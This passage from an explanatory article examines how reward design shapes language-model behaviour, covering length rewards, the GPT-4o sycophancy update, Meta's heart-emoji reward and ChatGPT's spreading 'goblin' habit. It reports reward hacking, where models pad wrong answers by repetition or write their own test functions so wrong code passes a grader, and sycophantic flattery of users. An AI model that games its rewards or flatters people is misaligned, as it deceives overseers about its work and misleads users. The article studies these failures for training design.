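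Yeo and colleagues replaced the single point with a reward that follows three rules. Right answers earn more than wrong ones. Short right answers earn more than long right answers. Short wrong answers lose more than long wrong ones, so that a model that can't yet solve a problem keeps thinking. A cosine curve joins the reward at length zero, r₀, to the reward at the maximum length, r_max. With half a wave between the two ends, the formula is

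reward = r_max + ½ (r₀ − r_max) (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

Right and wrong answers have separate values of r₀ and r_max, and an answer that reaches the maximum length gets a fixed penalty instead. For example, suppose the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.5 as length increases, and the reward for a wrong one rises from −1 to −0.5. At a quarter of the maximum length, a right answer gets 0.93 and a wrong one −0.93. At half the maximum, they get 0.75 and −0.75.

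The cosine reward made length and accuracy much steadier during training and improved results on other benchmarks. But when Yeo and colleagues let the reward for right answers rise with length, solutions grew explosively. Lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones also made solutions longer. Yeo and colleagues explain this as a kind of risk aversion, since the model needs to be more confident before it gains by stopping to answer.

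With enough training, the model exploited the third rule by repeating itself on hard questions to make its solutions longer, instead of learning to solve the problems. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. In the example above, padding a wrong answer from almost nothing to just under the limit gains nearly 0.5 points. Padding had also earned reward when training added up the scores for single steps.

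Repetition doesn't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, so the best policy for a problem the model can solve is still to solve it. But on problems it can't yet solve, every answer it has tried is wrong, and the longest are penalized least. GRPO's division by length has the same effect by accident. Yeo and colleagues trained with PPO in OpenRLHF, one of the five open-source packages in which Liu and colleagues found that division. Their models may therefore have been pushed to lengthen wrong answers by both the deliberate reward and the accidental division. The division could also have contributed to the growth under the simple reward.

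Yeo and colleagues fixed this by adding another term to the reward, a penalty for repeating a sequence of tokens. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole solution. They also gave it a lower discount factor than the reward for correctness, so that it mainly affected the tokens just before the repetition. A low discount factor for correctness was harmful because it made the model abandon any approach that didn't lead quickly to an answer. With the penalty, solutions became shorter and benchmark results improved. When few answers were right, however, the cosine reward encouraged length more strongly, so the repetition penalty also had to be stronger.

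For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with both terms raised the average score on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 49.7%. Starting from the same model, training with 1 point per correct answer collapsed. *Gazal-R1* (2025) used the cosine reward to train a medical model, and the model's text also grew gradually longer. The paper interprets this as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but padding would also make the text longer.

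### Language and format

A designer may want a model to reason in the user's language so that the user can follow the steps, but rewarding this preference can reduce accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and the designer adds 0.2 times the share of words in the user's language. A model that writes half its words in that language and solves 80% of problems earns 0.9 on average. One that uses only that language and solves 75% earns 0.95. Training then favours the less accurate model, which may be worthwhile if people need to read the reasoning but not if they only use the result.

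Format is often already part of the base reward, because a program has to find the final answer before checking it. The ByteDance team rewrote its mathematics questions so that every answer was a whole number, which simple rules can read reliably. Yeo and colleagues tested a rule-based checker on questions collected from the web. A model trained only on the questions with short answers scored 48.6% on a mathematics benchmark. A model trained with free-form questions included scored 45.4%, possibly because the checker rejected too many good answers.

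A required format can also make training look more effective than it is. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a prompt that asked for reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. The model averaged 7.9%, compared with 33.1% when it received only the question. Reinforcement learning on suitable questions raised the average to about 40% with either prompt. Most of the 32-point gain with the formatted prompt therefore reversed the drop caused by the unfamiliar format and did not reflect better mathematical ability.

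A small reward for following the format could speed up this recovery, because a model could earn it and learn from it even without solving any problems. The model would gain little by exploiting this reward if it is small compared with the reward for a correct solution and can be earned only once per answer. Penalties for the content of the reasoning are riskier, because a model can avoid them by continuing a behaviour without writing about it.

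### Predicted length as a potential

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between adding the cost of length to the objective and using length only as a guide during training. For the second purpose, they propose a potential function based on how many tokens an answer still needs. They train a network to predict this from the text so far, on a scale from −1 to 0. If n tokens remain, the target value is

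−(1 − γⁿ)

With γ = 0.997, one of the values used in the paper, this is −0.26 when 100 tokens remain and −0.95 when 1,000 remain. The prediction serves as the potential Φ, which is zero for the finished answer. The model receives the usual potential-based shaping term for every token.

If the prediction falls by one token at each step, the shaping reward is 0.003 per token. A token that cuts the predicted remainder from 1,000 to 200 gets a reward of 0.50, and one that raises it from 1,000 to 1,500 gets a penalty of about 0.04. Over a whole answer, the discounted rewards add up to −Φ(start). If the network predicts 1,000 tokens for a prompt, every answer to it gets a total of 0.95, whatever its length. This is why Zhang and colleagues say that their term rewards steps towards finishing but not short answers as such.

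They state that the claim holds only if the return uses the same discount factor as the shaping term, but the consequences of this condition are easy to miss. With γ = 0.997, a correct answer after 100 tokens is worth 0.74 points at the start, and one after 1,000 tokens is worth 0.05. The base reward would then strongly favour short answers even without shaping. If the designer leaves the return undiscounted, as is common for language models, but keeps γ = 0.997 in the shaping term, the shaping favours long answers. An answer that runs exactly to schedule would collect 0.003 points per token, or 3 points over 1,000 tokens. The designer could avoid both problems by leaving γ out of both the shaping term and the return, without changing the network's predictions.

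The predictor must also stay fixed while it scores an answer. It learns from the answers of a particular model, so it becomes less accurate as training changes that model, and a designer may want to update it. As with any changing potential, an update in the middle of an answer could stop the rewards from cancelling. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the predictor before reinforcement learning begins. Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials would allow updates between answers, provided a single version scored each whole answer. An outdated predictor would give worse guidance but wouldn't change the best policy.

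Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a model with this shaping term. They tested the predictor by using it to steer finished models, raising the probability of tokens that should lead to shorter answers. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, a small model steered to about 200 tokens solved 63% of problems, compared with 6% when a program cut off its answers at a similar average length. On AIME 2025, the original model scored 54.17% when steered, while the version trained with a penalty scored 51.25% at about the same length. The test is so small that this 3-point gap could be due to chance.

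These results show that the predictor contains useful information about length, but they don't show that it would help a model learn. It predicts a longer answer after words such as "wait" and "try", and a shorter one after "therefore" and "clearly". Used as a potential, it would tend to penalize the model for reconsidering and reward it for moving to a conclusion. The theorem guarantees that reconsidering remains the best choice where it was before, but a model early in training could still learn to conclude too soon.

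## Approval and style rewards in ChatGPT

A reward for sounding pleasant or playful is harder to check than one for length, because a designer can't just count tokens. OpenAI has described two cases in which such rewards changed ChatGPT in ways the company didn't want. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and from late 2025, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. Outsiders can't check either account, because OpenAI hasn't released the training data, the reward functions or the intermediate versions of the models. The causes below are the company's own findings, though experiments on open models support parts of them.

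### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Sycophancy* here means telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

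An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. User ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.12 points, and the other changes favour it by another 0.12. With either addition alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.08, so a team that tests each change separately would find no problem. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training favours flattery.

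OpenAI couldn't have made the ratings safe by turning them into potential-based shaping, because that would have removed the influence it wanted them to have on which answer was best. Pleasing users was part of the goal, so the ratings were partly base reward and partly shaping.

### What the tests missed

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

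The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it measured, among other things, the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward. A model that had learned to get approval by flattering people would do well on both. The designers of OpenAI Five had a better check because they could count the games it won as well as the reward it collected.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

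In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account in May, it also promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy.

### A measured trade-off at Meta

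Meta ran a similar experiment and published the reward weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would mark an answer with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same for all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

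| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness and safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Both slightly lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Helpfulness lower still, safety about the same as with 0.1 |

The model learned to end its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when hearts were given too much weight. Users often gave hearts when they ended a conversation warmly, so the reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, which people rarely reward with a heart. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, much as OpenAI's primary signal had limited sycophancy.

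Before this training, the reward model's scores had predicted the rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot, but none of those versions had been trained on the scores. As with over-optimised reward models generally, the scores' accuracy on ordinary answers didn't guarantee that they would be accurate for answers from a chatbot trained to score highly.

User ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 public versions of open models from different stages of training. When a question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only learned to predict text moved towards B, and moved further if the claim came from a professor. These text-prediction models largely kept their answer when a user objected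 to it. Every version with further training gave in to objections more often, including those that had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet been trained on preferences.

### Where the goblins came from

The second case involves ChatGPT's use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the two words several times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't publish the actual rates, so the words may still have been rare. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including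 ChatGPT's statement that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to puncture pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

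OpenAI then audited the rewards. It used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't measure how much higher they scored.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the word "goblin" itself earned the extra reward. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. A researcher could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Training would have encouraged goblins in either case, because it makes every part of a high-scoring answer more likely.

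### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without that prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise fits this explanation, but something else in the same training could have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't describe a run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether the reward was responsible.

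This transfer can happen because the same network generates all the answers. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt also changes weights that the model uses for all other prompts.

The habit could then reach later models through their training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate a given text word by word. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, even if nobody still rewards it for doing so. Its answers may then become examples for the model after that. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found that the habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

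OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The habit had outlasted the personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still in use during that training. The reward may have continued to contribute, but the examples in the fine-tuning data could have passed the habit on without it.

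### Why the theorem doesn't cover this

In the older cases, correcting the reward removed the fault. A designer who corrected the bicycle's reward and trained a new program would have had no reason to expect it to ride in circles. But OpenAI could have removed the Nerdy reward from a new model's training and still found goblins in its answers, because the training data included the old model's answers.

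The 1999 theorem compares the best policies for a single task with and without an added reward. We can treat every prompt as a possible starting state of one large task. An answer never moves the model from one prompt to another, and the Nerdy reward is zero for prompts outside the Nerdy personality. The reward therefore does not change the best answers to those prompts, so policy invariance holds for them. The model's answers to them changed anyway, because training on one prompt also altered its behaviour after others, and further training never brought it back to the optimum.

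The theorem doesn't cover later models. It applies to a learner with a given starting point, but here the output of one training run became the starting point of the next.

### Experiments on the spread of a habit

Researchers have since tested several of these steps separately. For the first, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which researchers deliberately biased the language model acting as judge. On both datasets, when the judge favoured certain words or self-praise, its scores kept rising while an unbiased judge's scores levelled off or fell. A bias towards a certain tone had no such effect on one dataset, and neither did a bias towards a certain format on the other. A small preference in a judge can therefore produce a verbal habit, but doesn't always.

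In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the spread experimentally. They had a model answer thousands of ordinary questions, mentioning a goblin every time, then fine-tuned small models to imitate the answers. Every training example had the same system prompt. They then tested whether the small models also mentioned goblins under other prompts.

Habits learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread to other prompts. One model, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and in 39% under others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between that prompt and others was 62 percentage points, so the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, Zhao and colleagues found that habits tended to spread further if the training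 prompt put the model in an internal state close to its usual one. They suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, and that training which changes this persona also affects all its other personas.

The result for the Nerdy sentence can be consistent with OpenAI's account, although it appears to contradict it. ChatGPT also mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response under the Nerdy prompt. Outside that prompt, a rare word can become several times more common and remain rare, but with hundreds of millions of people using the chatbot, users would still notice.

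Earlier training also matters. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins without a system prompt, then again under a persona prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three personas.

| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
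| Without a prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68% was already present after the first stage. Even so, the persona training raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points in a model that already had the habit, and by almost nothing in one that didn't. This suggests how a feedback loop could strengthen. If a model learns to mention goblins occasionally from general fine-tuning data, a later reward under one personality may spread the habit much more widely than it would in a model that started without it.

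These experiments used imitation rather than rewards, so they test the reuse of old answers better than the effect of the Nerdy reward. Zhao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on programming problems whose automatic grader had a loophole. A model could earn full reward by defining its own test function, which only had to run without an error. After training with a prompt for an expert programmer, Qwen3-4B combined a wrong solution with such a function in 50% of its answers. It did so in 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade reward hacking. The fault was in the base reward rather than a shaping term, but the result confirms that behaviour learned from rewards under one prompt can appear just as often under others.

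A training prompt can sometimes limit when a model shows a learned behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on undesirable behaviour with a system prompt that asked for it. Without that prompt, the models rarely showed the behaviour, but related prompts brought it back. For a model trained on insecure code, even an instruction to write secure code could bring it back. In Zhao and colleagues' programming task, a training prompt that described the loophole was only partly successful, and the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of its answers under the four test prompts.

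### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's answers fell. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Wired reported this instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation, according to Mother Jones. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblin mentions back. OpenAI gave no results for a model trained entirely after the changes to training.

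Filtering out creature words removes the most obvious route, but there may be others. In research on *subliminal learning*, a model told to love a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes comes to prefer the same animal. A word filter could not catch this because the lists contain only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that reduces computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights, so it may not occur in all training.

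Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with rewards. Their models wrote lists of invented words or numbers and learned only from the scores of a judge model that favoured one animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the trained model's preference moved measurably towards that animal, although the lists weren't allowed to include its name. The effect was small, and Kim and Choi illustrate its scale with a shift that changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models. Their results suggest checking the next model's behaviour as well as its data, though they don't show that OpenAI's filter failed.

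Zhao and colleagues propose a more direct fix that modifies the KL penalty. The usual penalty compares the trained model with its starting version on the training prompts. Theirs compares them without a system prompt, so the model can change under the training prompt but has to keep its ordinary behaviour. In the goblin experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61%.

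The new penalty also cut cheating in the programming task to at most 0.2% of answers under any of the four prompts. The usual penalty stopped the cheating too, but the model learned less. With the training prompt, the model solved 38% of the problems before training, 40.7% after training with the usual penalty, and 44.2% after training with the new one. These differences are uncertain because each figure is an average of only three runs.

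Either penalty can only preserve the behaviour a model starts with. If fine-tuning on old answers has already taught the starting model to mention goblins, a penalty for departing from that model will help preserve this behaviour.
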